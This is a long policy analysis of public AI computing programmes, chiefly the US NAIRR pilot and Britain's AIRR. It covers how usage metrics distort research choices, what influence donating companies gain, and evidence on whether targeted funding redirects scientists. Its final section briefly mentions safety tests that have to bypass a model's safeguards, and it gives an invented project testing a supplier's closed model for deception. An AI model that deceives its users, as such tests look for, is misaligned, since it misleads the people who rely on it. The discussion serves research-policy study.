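Economists call this the multitask problem. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed it in a 1991 paper on incentive contracts. When a worker's duties compete for time and the employer can measure only some of them, rewarding the measured duties draws effort away from the rest. A teacher paid by test results, for instance, may spend less time encouraging curiosity or clear thinking.

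A simplified version of their result gives the best reward for the measured duty when the other has no usable measure:

best reward = B₁ − k × B₂

B₁ is the value of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the same for unmeasured work. k is how much unmeasured work the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured work. The full version reduces the reward further when the measure is unreliable and the worker dislikes risk.

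Suppose an extra hour spent recruiting NAIRR users is worth 10, and an extra hour helping a difficult project is worth 8. If each hour of recruiting takes half an hour from the difficult project, the best reward for that hour is 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6. If it takes a full hour, the best reward falls to 2. If it takes a full hour and the difficult project is worth 12 an hour, the result is −2, and the sponsor shouldn't reward recruiting at all. Holmström and Milgrom used this reasoning to explain why many employers pay a fixed salary even when they could measure part of the job.

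Two invented projects, each using 50,000 GPU-hours, show how this might affect research. In the first, twelve people build a tool that finds faults in factory parts. In the second, three people test a popular method for making chatbots refuse dangerous requests and find that it usually fails. Six other teams then drop their plans to build on the method, which would have taken 40,000 GPU-hours per team. The scorecard gives one point for each person served, ten for a paper at a leading conference and fifteen for a patent.

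| | Factory tool | Failed replication |
|---|---|---|
| People served | 12 | 3 |
| Conference papers | 2 | 0 |
| Patents | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | **47** | **3** |
| GPU-hours saved for other teams | 0 | 240,000 |

The replication saved nearly five times the computing it used, but scored only 3. A manager with room for one more project and a review in six months would be tempted to choose another factory tool, even if they didn't dislike replications or fear their conclusions. This would steer research, and it would be hard for an outsider to see because no call for proposals would mention it.

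Adding a line for hours saved wouldn't solve the problem. Nobody knows for certain what the six teams would have done, and researchers who wanted a high score could guess generously.

NSF has not proposed a points system like this one, and the theory may exaggerate the effect on NAIRR, because scientists care about their reputations as well as their funding and NSF's reviewers can read a report instead of adding up points. The operations centre doesn't choose projects yet. If it takes over the review of requests by about autumn 2028, as its terms allow, it will help choose the projects that make it look successful when it is itself reviewed. Until then, the measures are more likely to affect whom the centre recruits, helps and publicises.

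### Britain's cancelled computers

A change of government can disrupt the cycle, as it did in Britain. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing plans that its Conservative predecessor had announced within the previous year. Of this, £800 million was for a national supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million was to expand AIRR. Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for the supercomputer. The government said it had inherited billions of pounds of unfunded commitments. Isambard-AI and Dawn had separate funding and went ahead.

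The government revived the plans within a year. In January 2025 it accepted a recommendation in its AI Opportunities Action Plan to make AIRR at least twenty times larger by 2030. That June it announced about £1 billion for the expansion and up to £750 million for Edinburgh. AIRR's funding was double the amount the government had shelved ten months earlier, while Edinburgh's was slightly less than its shelved amount.

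Ministers gave reasons for the cancellation that had nothing to do with the quality of the research, and neither machine had any users who could have produced results. The main changes in those ten months were to the government's budget and its view of AI as a source of growth. The government restored the money to promote that growth, and a month later the Compute Roadmap put national priorities first among its principles for allocating time. This looks like a bargain in which researchers got much more computing and ministers got more say over its use, although nobody appears to have described it that way.

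The Roadmap also promised multi-year funding, so that computing would not depend on one-off announcements. The government has partly kept this promise. The Treasury's 2025 Spending Review set budgets for investment up to 2029–30 and for day-to-day costs up to 2028–29, which gives the people who buy and run the machines more time to plan than their American counterparts have. But the Treasury intends to hold another review in 2027, and a new government or a bad year could lead it to revise the budgets. Most researchers also still can't plan that far ahead. AIRR's 2026 open access call offered six or twelve months, so a team with a five-year research question would have to reapply at least once a year, even though the machine has a multi-year budget.

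### The case for keeping score

Programme managers can reasonably reply that if a programme doesn't measure its use, its resources are easier to waste and its budget is easier to cut. If a cloud company pledged a million GPU-hours and researchers used only 100,000 because the software was too difficult, a simple usage table would show the shortfall, and the centre could improve the software or ask for something more useful. Counts by state and institution can also show whether a programme that claims to widen access keeps serving the same few universities.

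Usage figures also help a programme's supporters in Congress defend its budget. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, argues that NSF lost its standing with the White House while the spending committees kept defending it. Both committees named a sum for NAIRR in 2026, when many other NSF programmes got only general support or no mention. NAIRR could tell them that it had served more than 400 research teams and educators across 48 states in its first 18 months. It is impossible to know how much that helped, but serving 48 states gives most senators a reason to care about the programme.

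A record of success can protect machines that already have users, but the British case suggests that it can't do much for a machine that nobody has built and may not help any programme when a finance ministry needs to save money quickly.

Holmström and Milgrom's argument suggests that sponsors can keep measuring, but should keep the reward for any one number modest when important work goes uncounted, or separate the measured duties from the others. NAIRR could judge its website and help desk by numbers and ask independent scientists to review a sample of its projects, including those that found nothing. NSF has allowed for this by keeping the option to appoint a separate evaluator or an advisory board for the whole programme. The centre must also set up a forum in which users elect their own chair and board, who could object if the measures started to distort the work. The updated plan for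 measuring success should show early on whether the centre counts anything that would give it a reason to support a failed replication.

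## What influence do companies gain by supplying the resources?

Companies pledged about $80 million to the NAIRR pilot, compared with an announced $30 million of federal money. A supplier can gain influence by choosing topics, setting the terms of use, or making researchers reliant on its tools, and it can do one of these without the others. For example, a chip maker may have no view on what a chemist studies but still gain a customer for the rest of the chemist's career because the chemist has come to rely on its tools.

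### What companies give

In January 2024 NSF named 25 partners outside government. Its list, which includes some non-profits, has since grown to 28. The table shows some of the pledges on the list.

| Partner | Pledge | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million in support, including $24 million of cloud computing | No set topic |
| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits, plus access to models | No set topic |
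| Amazon Web Services | Credits for at least 20 projects | Building, training and deploying models |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for its models | AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts |
| Anthropic | Access to its Claude model for 10 researchers | Climate change |
| Cerebras | Time on its AI computers, plus staff time | No set topic |
| Vocareum | $2.4 million in teaching software and cloud time | Classes for 20,000 students |

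Nvidia and Microsoft account for $50 million, more than 60 per cent of the private total. Their contributions probably cost them less than that, because a cloud company can run donated work on idle machines and still value the credits at roughly the price customers pay.

Applicants to the NAIRR Pilot can name a resource or tick "Choose for me". If the chosen resource is too full for an approved project, the pilot moves the project to another that has room, so a team that asked for a university's supercomputer could end up on a company's cloud. Each resource may have its own eligibility rules, which limit where a project can go. Privacy and security also differ between suppliers.

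Some gifts suit only large projects. Nvidia gave each team at least four of its DGX machines for a month or more. Each machine has eight GPUs, so even the minimum was about 23,000 GPU-hours, more than many teams could use in a month.

### Who chooses the topics?

Most companies' pledges leave the research subject open, but at the launch FedScoop identified OpenAI's and Anthropic's as exceptions. In both cases the company decided which subject deserved help. Such conditions can help a neglected field. OpenAI set aside credits for safety researchers, who soon had to compete with many other fields for NAIRR's computing time, and the pledge's term "evaluations" is broad enough to include tests that embarrass OpenAI. Anthropic's offer was for climate research, which NAIRR later left out of its focus areas.

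Cerebras offered staff time to help with "project selection, definition and success". This is routine if its engineers only advise on whether a program will run on the company's unusual chips. Choosing between proposals would be a much larger role, and it is unclear from NSF's list which of the two Cerebras offered.

Microsoft's Deep Partnerships offer of August 2025 went furthest. UCF's *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* (2025), a notice to University of Central Florida researchers, describes up to three projects, each with credits worth up to $3.5 million. But AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*, from a network for AI in health research, can be read as offering $3.5 million in total. If the Florida notice is right, the three projects could have received $10.5 million, more than half of Microsoft's original pledge.

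All proposals were welcome, but Microsoft's Discovery team was "particularly interested" in drug discovery, new materials and chip design. Every project would get access to Microsoft Discovery, a commercial platform on which AI agents help with research and development. The topics therefore matched work for which the company hoped to sell its product, although many scientists would also have picked them.

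It is less clear who selected the projects. Applications went through NAIRR's website, and Microsoft's *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (2025) names seven finalists but not the judges or the winners. The Florida notice describes Microsoft as seeking the projects and planning to support them, so the company probably had a large say in the selection, and NSF may have too.

All seven finalists are close to the preferred topics. Two work on materials, two on chip design and three on Alzheimer's disease or ALS, a fatal nerve disease. One of the Alzheimer's teams wants to analyse brain scans, which is only loosely related to drug discovery, so the judges didn't apply the list rigidly. But no finalist came from a field like linguistics or economics. Without a list of the rejected proposals, outsiders can't tell whether teams from such fields lost or never applied.

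The timetable also favoured teams that already had finished code and staff in place. Applications closed on 15 September 2025, projects were due to start on 1 October, and the credits expired on 15 June 2026. A team with the full $3.5 million would have had to spend about $13,600 a day to use it all, which is hard to do sensibly without that preparation.

Microsoft steered research here under the name of a public programme. Researchers with other interests could still use NAIRR's ordinary route, and the finalists proposed their own questions within the topics. But NSF could reasonably have required Microsoft to publish who judged the proposals and by what criteria, as it would for its own competitions.

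### Can a researcher publish a damaging test?

Like NAIRR itself, Microsoft's offer required open results. Recipients had to be ready to publish their findings, make their data and software public as far as possible, and give follow-up interviews about their experience. The interviews are useful market research for Microsoft, but the notice did not give the company a right to approve papers.

The difficulty is more likely to come before publication. Suppose a team uses OpenAI's donated credits to test whether a model reveals private information, and finds that it often does. NAIRR's rules favour publishing the result, but OpenAI's ordinary terms of service still apply to the account. AI companies commonly forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, which some tests have to do. Neither NSF's list of pledges nor the pilot's answers to applicants' questions includes a promise that a team will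 keep its access after an unwelcome finding, or that the company will renew the credits.

How much this matters depends on the form of the gift. Meta offered to support research on its Llama models "consistent with applicable model licenses". A researcher who has downloaded a Llama model can keep testing that copy, although the licence still restricts its use. A researcher who uses a model over the internet depends on the company's servers and may reveal the test to the company. Safety researchers face further limits when they test closed models. The team in the example could instead use OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which also offered them on its own cloud. Its results would then depend on the terms set by Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI.

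Of the resources companies donate, cloud credits are the easiest to use against the donor's interests. A team can use Microsoft credits to test another company's model, and Microsoft has little reason to object. A harsh test of Microsoft's own products would be more awkward, but the team could move that experiment to a government machine if one had space.

### Relying on one supplier

Companies can become hard to replace without restricting anyone. Nvidia licensed its AI software to the national supercomputing centres in the pilot and ran workshops, boot camps and hackathons for users. One team at the University of Michigan trained a family of chemistry models on 40 Nvidia GPUs from its NAIRR allocation, then used 200,000 GPU-hours on Polaris, a government supercomputer. Nvidia's packaged software saved the team effort by letting it work the same way on both systems, which was possible because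 Polaris also runs on Nvidia chips.

A researcher who avoids company clouds usually still relies on Nvidia, whose chips also power Britain's Isambard-AI. NAIRR provides some alternatives. AMD, Intel, Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova, which all compete with Nvidia in some way, joined the pilot. Researchers may find that these companies' chips suit their work, but rewriting software for a new chip takes time away from research.

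*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the computing used to train notable AI models has been doubling about every five months. At that rate, it grows 64-fold in the two and a half years that NAIRR has been running. A gift that supported a fairly ambitious experiment in 2024 would support only a modest one now, so a programme has to keep going back to its suppliers to stay near the leading edge.

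A project at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, reduces reliance on closed AI models but deepens reliance on Nvidia. In August 2025 NSF announced $75 million for Ai2 to build open AI models for science, with a further $77 million from Nvidia. Accounts of Nvidia's share differ. Nextgov's *NVIDIA, NSF join forces with nonprofit to bring AI to scientific research* (2025) reports that Nvidia is giving hardware and software on top of the $77 million, while CPS-VO's *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models* describes the $77 million as technology, resources and expertise. If the second account is right, about half of the project's budget consists largely of Nvidia's products and staff time.

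The computers began work in May 2026, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026). They use Nvidia's B300 systems, and Ai2 runs them with the cloud company Cirrascale. Ai2 leads the project with four universities, and other scientists benefit mainly from the finished models, training data and methods it releases. This openness allows research that would be impossible with a closed model. For example, Yuan He, formerly of the University of Oxford, used an earlier Ai2 model to study how the frequency of names in the training data affects a model's handling of equivalent facts.

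Ai2 also estimates that exploratory work can take 82 per cent of the effort of training a model. Companies usually keep that work to themselves, so other teams repeat the same mistakes. If Ai2 publishes it, a university with few GPUs can learn from it without paying to repeat the experiments.

Unlike a company that sells access to a model, Nvidia makes money whichever model succeeds, so it has little reason to suppress a finding that a particular model is biased or unsafe. It has more to lose from evidence that researchers need fewer chips or could use a rival's. So far, Ai2 has published evidence that they need fewer chips. One of its new designs matches earlier models in some cases with about half the training data. Nvidia has not visibly discouraged this work, and may expect cheaper training to attract more customers.

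### The warning from AI Now and Data & Society

Two American institutes that study technology's effects on society objected to NAIRR before it existed. In a submission to the federal task force, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021) argued that the government would have to license computing from the largest technology companies to get enough in the short to medium term. Public money would then "expand and entrench" the power that the programme was supposed to spread. Those companies also supply the software researchers use, so they would influence how people do AI research as well as where. A government that depended on these companies would also find it harder to regulate them.

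The institutes also thought the plan defined AI research too narrowly. Lawyers, historians and community groups had exposed many of AI's harms without using large computers. Their submission recommended spending the money on such work, on scholarships and on public consultation, and ending corporate co-funding of NSF's AI research institutes.

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which had campaigned for a national resource, took a different view of commercial clouds. The submission quotes the institute's director, John Etchemendy, who argued that commercial providers were doing the innovation and that a government supercomputer centre would be "obsolete within a few years". But Stanford's blueprint for a national research cloud, also from 2021, recommended paying for commercial cloud time at first, because that was quick, while trying out publicly owned machines that might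 cost less under steady use. NSF now defends combining public and private provision, arguing that neither the government nor the private sector could fill the gap alone.

Evidence from the pilot partly supports each side. The critics were too pessimistic about public machines. Summit, a government supercomputer, supplied most of the capacity that CSET counted in 2024. It was still doing useful work six years after it opened, which also counts against Etchemendy's prediction.

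In the pilot, companies mostly gave computing away rather than being paid for it, as critics had expected them to be. But free credits can create future customers, and an apparent pause on three company clouds in 2025 suggests the gifts were temporary. Microsoft now directs researchers to CloudBank, an NSF-backed service for using commercial clouds. If taxpayers end up paying for that computing time, the arrangement will look more like the one the critics described.

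The 2021 submission's point about hardware has held up best, because researchers still depend on Nvidia even when the computers are publicly owned. The pilot cannot show whether dependence on suppliers makes regulators more lenient. Sarah Myers West, who signed the submission, was still sceptical of the programme in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024), three months after the pilot began.

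### Does company support change the research?

Companies have become much more involved in academic AI. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on language processing and sorted their authors by employer. Overall, 27.65 per cent of the papers had at least one company-affiliated author, and in 2024 more than a third did. Only about a tenth of those papers came entirely from company-affiliated authors, so most were collaborations. The study defines every such affiliation as a conflict of interest, but it doesn't test whether company-affiliated authors reached different conclusions from others.

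*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) uses acknowledgements to identify the funders of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share with company funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for those with no declared funding.

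One study found a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations. That would explain less than 2 per cent of the variation in citations, not the 13.3 per cent the study reports. The correlation also doesn't show that company money makes papers influential, because companies may fund researchers who are already successful.

The evidence that company funding narrows research is also weaker than the study's full title suggests. Company-funded papers cited one another about 2 percentage points more than average, but the excess was larger among publicly funded papers and among unfunded ones. The ten most-cited fields received 77 per cent of the citations in company-funded papers, 75 per cent in publicly funded papers and 72 per cent in the rest. Publicly funded papers focused more on theory. These differences are real but small, and the data end before NAIRR began.

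Evidence from medicine is more worrying. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a review of nutrition research in which studies paid for entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion as those with no industry money. Neither AI study measures anything comparable. A food company that pays for a trial of its own drink has a more direct interest in the result than a cloud company has in a paper about proteins. The nutrition figure is therefore more relevant to tests of a donor's own model than to NAIRR projects in general.

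In-kind contributions are especially hard to study because researchers may not declare them. Gnewuch and Ruas could find only the support that authors acknowledged. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) reports that researchers differ in whether they declare past funding, special access to data and collaboration as competing interests. When Bosten and Kleinberg wrote, the main language-processing association did not require conflict-of-interest statements at its conferences. A scientist who would declare a cheque from Microsoft might not think to mention $50,000 of free computing, particularly if it came through a government programme.

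## Does steering money and computing time change what scientists study?

A computing programme can support more projects in a priority area without any researcher changing what they study. Suppose a programme adds battery research to its priority areas, and the number of battery projects it supports rises from 10 to 20. Some researchers may have dropped another topic to work on batteries. Others may have used the word "battery" to describe work they had already planned. Battery specialists who had never applied before may also have replaced people in other fields who stopped applying. The programme's figures would be the same in every case.

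| Response | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Changing topic | A researcher's papers move towards the priority area and draw on different earlier work |
| Relabelling | Applications use the call's terms, but the applicant's methods, data and citations stay the same |
| Staying away | Eligible researchers in other fields apply less often than before |
| Replacement | Different people receive awards, but each of them keeps working on the same topics |

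To tell these responses apart, an analyst needs to know not only which projects succeeded but also who applied and lost, who could have applied but didn't, and what they all published before and after. Researchers have assembled such records for cash grants.

### What it costs to move a scientist

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. Most NIH applicants propose their own topics, but the agency also issues targeted calls, typically offering $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow subject such as treating opioid abuse. Staff told Myers that they often use these calls to fund topics where the NIH has no active grants. Congress also asks for particular topics, though staff tend to broaden its requests. For example, after the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, they included a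 Zika vaccine in a wider call on dangerous pathogens.

Myers paired each scientist who could have applied with each funding call they could have answered, which gave about 20.2 million pairs. The average chance that a scientist answered a given call was roughly 1 in 1,800. Myers estimated how that chance varied with the money on offer and with how far the call's topic was from the scientist's earlier papers.

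To measure distance, he used a formula that the National Library of Medicine developed to find related articles:

similarity of a and b = sum over all topics of (weight in a × weight in b)

weight of a topic in a document = prominence in that document × √(1 ÷ frequency in all documents)

The two square roots are multiplied, so a shared topic that is 100 times rarer counts 100 times as much if it is equally prominent. Two papers on the same obscure virus therefore score as much more similar than two papers that both use mice.

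After measuring both in standard deviations and allowing for expected competition, Myers found that a call's similarity to a scientist's existing work had roughly three to six times as much effect on the chance of applying as money did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) adds that being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Targeted calls therefore mostly attract people who already work on similar topics.

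Myers used these two effects to calculate how much more funding it would take to get a scientist to change direction. In his example, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. An easy next project would be a similar trial of a dengue vaccine, while a more typical one would be a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. The two projects differ by one standard deviation. To choose the typical project, the scientist would need about four times as much expected funding (the size of the grant adjusted for the chance of winning it). A draft abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the increase at $1 million a year.

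*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) also estimated that a scientist would expect about $4 million to change direction by 30 per cent, which is more than the NIH awards through any of its common grants. Myers inferred these estimates from scientists' decisions to apply, and the NIH did not offer anyone $4 million to move.

Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. He also found that targeted calls may be good value despite the cost of switching topics, because more productive scientists pursue them, which can benefit a funder even if nobody changes topic.

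### New topics or new labels?

Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, studied 10,475 British grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. They matched researchers whose grants had aims set by the funder with similar researchers who had proposed their own. The first group changed topic more during the grant, but both groups tended to return to their original interests after it ended.

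Madsen and Nielsen's study is useful evidence that researchers change more than their vocabulary. They sorted papers into topics by their citations, so a physicist could not appear to change topics just by using the funder's terms. Myers's measure relies on the content of the text, which wording changes can more easily distort. He could have found similar results if scientists had used a funding call's language while the money lasted and then dropped it.

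*Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026) compared scientists who applied to targeted calls in Sweden with similar scientists who did not. The applicants' research moved further towards the subject of the call, and at about the same rate whether or not they won funding. They may already have been heading that way. Or writing the application may have given them ideas and collaborators that they kept after being rejected, in which case a call with 100 applicants and 20 awards could influence all 100. Mancuso and Broström do not claim to have settled which explanation is right.

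Grant applications also don't always show how scientists will use the money. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, describe how Mario Capecchi asked the NIH in 1980 to support three projects. Reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, on altering specific genes in mammalian cells. He got the grant and put almost all his effort into the third project. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel prize for the work in 2007.

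Capecchi didn't hide the project, and one famous success doesn't show how often other scientists depart from their proposals. But Azoulay and colleagues describe a more common practice that can have a similar effect. NIH reviewers insist on preliminary results, so many scientists propose work that is already well advanced. A grant for that work could leave them with time and money for research the reviewers never saw.

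Researchers may have a financial incentive to add AI to their applications. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (2026) classes 15.9 per cent of 58,746 NIH projects from fiscal year 2025 as AI-related. Their average award was $675,129, which is 13.4 per cent more than the $595,135 average for other projects. AI projects may simply cost more, so the difference does not show that researchers are relabelling their work.

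Interviews could reveal more about researchers' motives. For *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical scientists about what had prompted them to switch. A similar study could ask applicants for computing time which project they had planned before they read the call. A funder could also remove the terms the call emphasises from a sample of proposals and ask specialists whether the work described was new for that team.

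### Funding that tolerates failure

A funder can also change the direction of research without naming any topics. Azoulay and colleagues compared ordinary NIH grants with appointments at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American non-profit. An NIH grant typically lasted three to five years and paid for a defined project. HHMI appointed researchers, usually for five years, and expected them to take risks. It normally renewed appointments at least once, and it gave researchers it dropped two more years of funding to wind down their work.

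Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists in similar fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and still depended largely on other grants, especially from the NIH. They excluded 49 people who had no good match in the other group, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners.

The prize winners were still less accomplished on average, so Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to those who most resembled the scientists HHMI chose. Each winner's weight was proportional to p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the winner's estimated chance of an HHMI appointment. Someone with a 50 per cent chance counts nine times as much as someone with a 10 per cent chance. They then compared how much each group's output had changed since before the appointments.

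| Papers published | Estimated effect of an HHMI appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers in the top 5% for citations | 55% more |
| Papers in the top 1% for citations | 96% more |
| Papers cited less than the scientist's previous worst | 35% more |

The last row comes from a simpler comparison of the two groups after the appointments, but it is the most interesting because a panel that merely picked rising stars would not be expected to get more flops. HHMI's scientists also moved further from their old subjects, with about 10 per cent less overlap between the keywords of their earlier and later papers.

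HHMI's generous research budgets complicate this result, and its scientists did not publish more papers per dollar. The panel may also have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. These were elite biologists, so an average research group might use the same freedom less well.

HHMI's scientists and the comparison group had similar output for the first three years, and HHMI's scientists pulled ahead only four to five years after their appointments. A twelve-month NAIRR allocation would have ended long before then. HHMI was also more lenient at first. It dropped 15.5 per cent of its scientists at the first review and 28 per cent of the rest at the second, whereas researchers with yearly computing awards have to show evidence of success almost at once.

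### Do more chips change AI research?

Studies of computing mostly compare published papers, so they provide weaker evidence of cause and effect. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. It measured computing power by multiplying the number of chips in each paper's largest reported set-up by the chips' top speed.

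Computing power was much more concentrated than citations or awards. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most computing power had at least 83.9 per cent of the reported total, but no more than 32 per cent of the citations and 33 per cent of the awards. Papers with ten times as much computing power ranked about 3.5 percentile points higher in citations.

Chips may still matter more than this result suggests, because Chen and colleagues ranked each paper only against others on the same topic. Papers on AI agents, code and language modelling reported using a lot of computing power, while papers on syntax and sentiment reported less. If a researcher switched from syntax to agents because of a new machine, the comparison would miss any extra readers the new topic brought. Also, only 38.5 per cent of the papers gave enough detail for the full calculation.

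Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, looked at 5,889 papers accepted by eight conferences. Greater access to GPUs was associated with higher acceptance rates and more citations, but the typical paper used only four GPUs. Papers on pre-training, the first and most compute-intensive stage of building a model, used significantly more GPUs than papers on adapting or running existing models, and made up only 13.3 per cent of the total. This is consistent with a shortage of chips keeping academics away from pre-training, though some may just find the later stages more interesting.

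Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 lead authors and found that papers are an unreliable record of how much computing the research used. Among authors whose actual GPU use could be compared with the figure in their paper, 46.4 per cent had used more GPUs than they reported, sometimes for experiments they left out. Neither study can measure how many projects researchers never began because they lacked the computers.

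There could be many such missing projects. In a 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, 85 per cent of academic AI researchers reported having no budget for cloud computing. The shortage also affects careers. According to Gil and Jha, some professors spend a day or more each week at a company, or take long leave to work at one, and universities allow this to avoid losing them altogether. Better public machines might therefore influence where some academics work sooner than what they publish.

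### Which fields have used NAIRR?

The first NAIRR awards suggest that a programme can have a priority theme without excluding other subjects. In May 2024, NSF announced 35 projects, all from a call whose main theme was safe, secure and trustworthy AI. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* mentions work on language model safety and synthetic data for privacy, but also a model for aquatic sciences and a way to identify agricultural pests. The White House (2024) also described a mix of responsible AI and research in other sectors.

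According to NVIDIA, the NAIRR pilot supported more than 700 projects in its first two years, including work on proteins and outbreaks of infectious disease. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes a search for energy-storage materials and a project to make science videos accessible to deaf students. These examples show the programme's range, but they don't show each field's share, because NSF and its suppliers have good reason to publicise a varied selection.

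Sorting the pilot's public project list by field and date would give those shares. Adding each project leader's earlier papers would also help separate people who changed topic from newcomers who already worked on it.

### Winners were different before they won

Simply comparing winners with unsuccessful applicants would make almost any programme look effective. Suppose NAIRR's winners published three papers a year before their awards and four afterwards, while unsuccessful applicants went from two to two and a half. The winners now lead by one and a half papers a year, but they already led by one, so the most obvious estimate of the benefit is half a paper a year. Even this may be too high, because NAIRR's reviewers look for experienced teams that are ready to start, and such teams might have improved faster without the awards.

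Evidence from the Netherlands shows that funded applicants look stronger when compared with everyone who was rejected, and weaker when compared with only the best of them. *Past performance, peer review, and project selection* (van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff, 2009) found that a social science funder could tell above-average applicants from below-average ones, but that the best of those it rejected had stronger records than the people it funded. *A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals* (Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar, 2009) found the same pattern for citations among 671 applications in the social sciences and 668 in the life sciences.

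Partial randomisation, which UKRI can use for AIRR, would avoid this problem. If 30 projects tied and there were only enough computing hours for 10, a draw would produce winners and losers who differed only by chance. A large later difference between the two groups would then probably come from the computing time.

One draw would detect only a very large effect. Suppose the outcome is the percentage of a researcher's papers in the priority area, and it typically varies by 30 percentage points between people. The margin of uncertainty is:

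standard error = 30 × √(1/10 + 1/20) ≈ 11.6 points

An effect usually has to be about twice the standard error to stand out from chance, which means 23 points for a single draw with 10 winners and 20 losers. Ten such draws would reduce the threshold to about 7 points. UKRI would need to combine several calls to get that many draws, and to track the losers, some of whom would find computing time elsewhere.

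A draw would also test only the effect of the computing hours, because everyone in it has already written a proposal to suit the priority list. If British applicants behave like the Swedish ones, winners and losers could both move towards the priority areas, and comparing them would show no difference. To test the list itself, a programme could choose at random which rounds had priority areas and which were open to any subject, then compare who applied and what they proposed.

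### From cash to GPU-hours

Findings about cash grants apply only partly to computing time, which is worth little to researchers whose questions don't need it. A cash grant for battery research could attract a chemist who works entirely at a laboratory bench, but 50,000 GPU-hours would not, unless the chemist had a model to train and someone to train it. A priority list for computing is therefore likely to draw fewer people into new fields than a similar list for grants, and more likely to change which computational researchers receive computing time.

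The sums are also smaller. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the 75,000 GPU-hours in the model NAIRR request would be worth $150,000, compared with the extra $1 million a year in Myers's draft. But a machine-learning team may need less money to change subjects than a biologist does. The team can often use the same chips and much of the same code, while the biologist may need new equipment, and single items often cost more than $100,000. If a team already has staff and a grant but no machine, a modest allocation could determine which of its ideas it pursues.

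Free computing may affect scientists' methods more than their topics. A linguist who wants to understand a dialect could spend a year recording its speakers or train a model on existing recordings. AIRR would help only with the model. If the linguist chose the model for that reason, a count of research topics would show no change.

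## What does this mean for AI safety researchers?

AI safety researchers try to find, understand and prevent harmful behaviour by AI systems, and to stop people misusing them. Some of their results improve products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, grew partly out of safety research and then helped companies turn language models into chatbots people would pay for. Other results can be unwelcome to companies or governments, such as a finding that a company's model deceives its users or that software a ministry relies on makes serious mistakes.

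Governments can easily justify research that improves products by arguing that it promotes growth. When DSIT (2025) launched a grant scheme for AI security research, it tied the scheme to faster adoption of AI and higher productivity. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) defends new security spending partly on the grounds that it will reassure investors and help businesses adopt AI. A finding that a company should withdraw its product fits that argument badly, even if it prevents a great deal of harm.

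An official who wants to avoid unfavourable findings could screen proposals by whose system the team wants to test, but not by what the test will find, since nobody knows that before running it.

### Three projects under the current rules

The three projects below are invented. The table applies NAIRR's existing guidance and the rules that AIRR used in 2026.

| Project | US route and priority area | UK route and priority area | Criterion it might fail | Who could object |
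|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting an open-weight model | NAIRR research request; safety and reliability, or the goal on interpretability | Open access call; AI for scientific discovery | US: the computing estimate. UK: match with a priority area | Hardly anyone |
| Testing a supplier's closed model for deception | NAIRR request for company credits; safety and reliability | Open access call, for supporting work only; AI for scientific discovery | US: feasibility. UK: need for more GPU time | The supplier |
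| Showing that a government's AI system fails | NAIRR start-up allocation; safety and reliability | Gateway; no priority area needed | US: need for advanced computing. UK: little risk at this size | The agency that uses the system |

Anybody can download and run an open-weight model. The team studying it would record the model's internal activity as it answers questions, and look for patterns that appear when an answer is false. Running 16 chips for five months would take about 58,000 GPU-hours. The team can't say how many runs it will need until it has seen the first patterns, which makes it hard to write the precise estimate NAIRR's reviewers want. Few people would have a reason to object to the study, because the developer has already given the model away and may learn something useful. But if the team chose a Chinese model such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, an American computing centre might raise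 security concerns.

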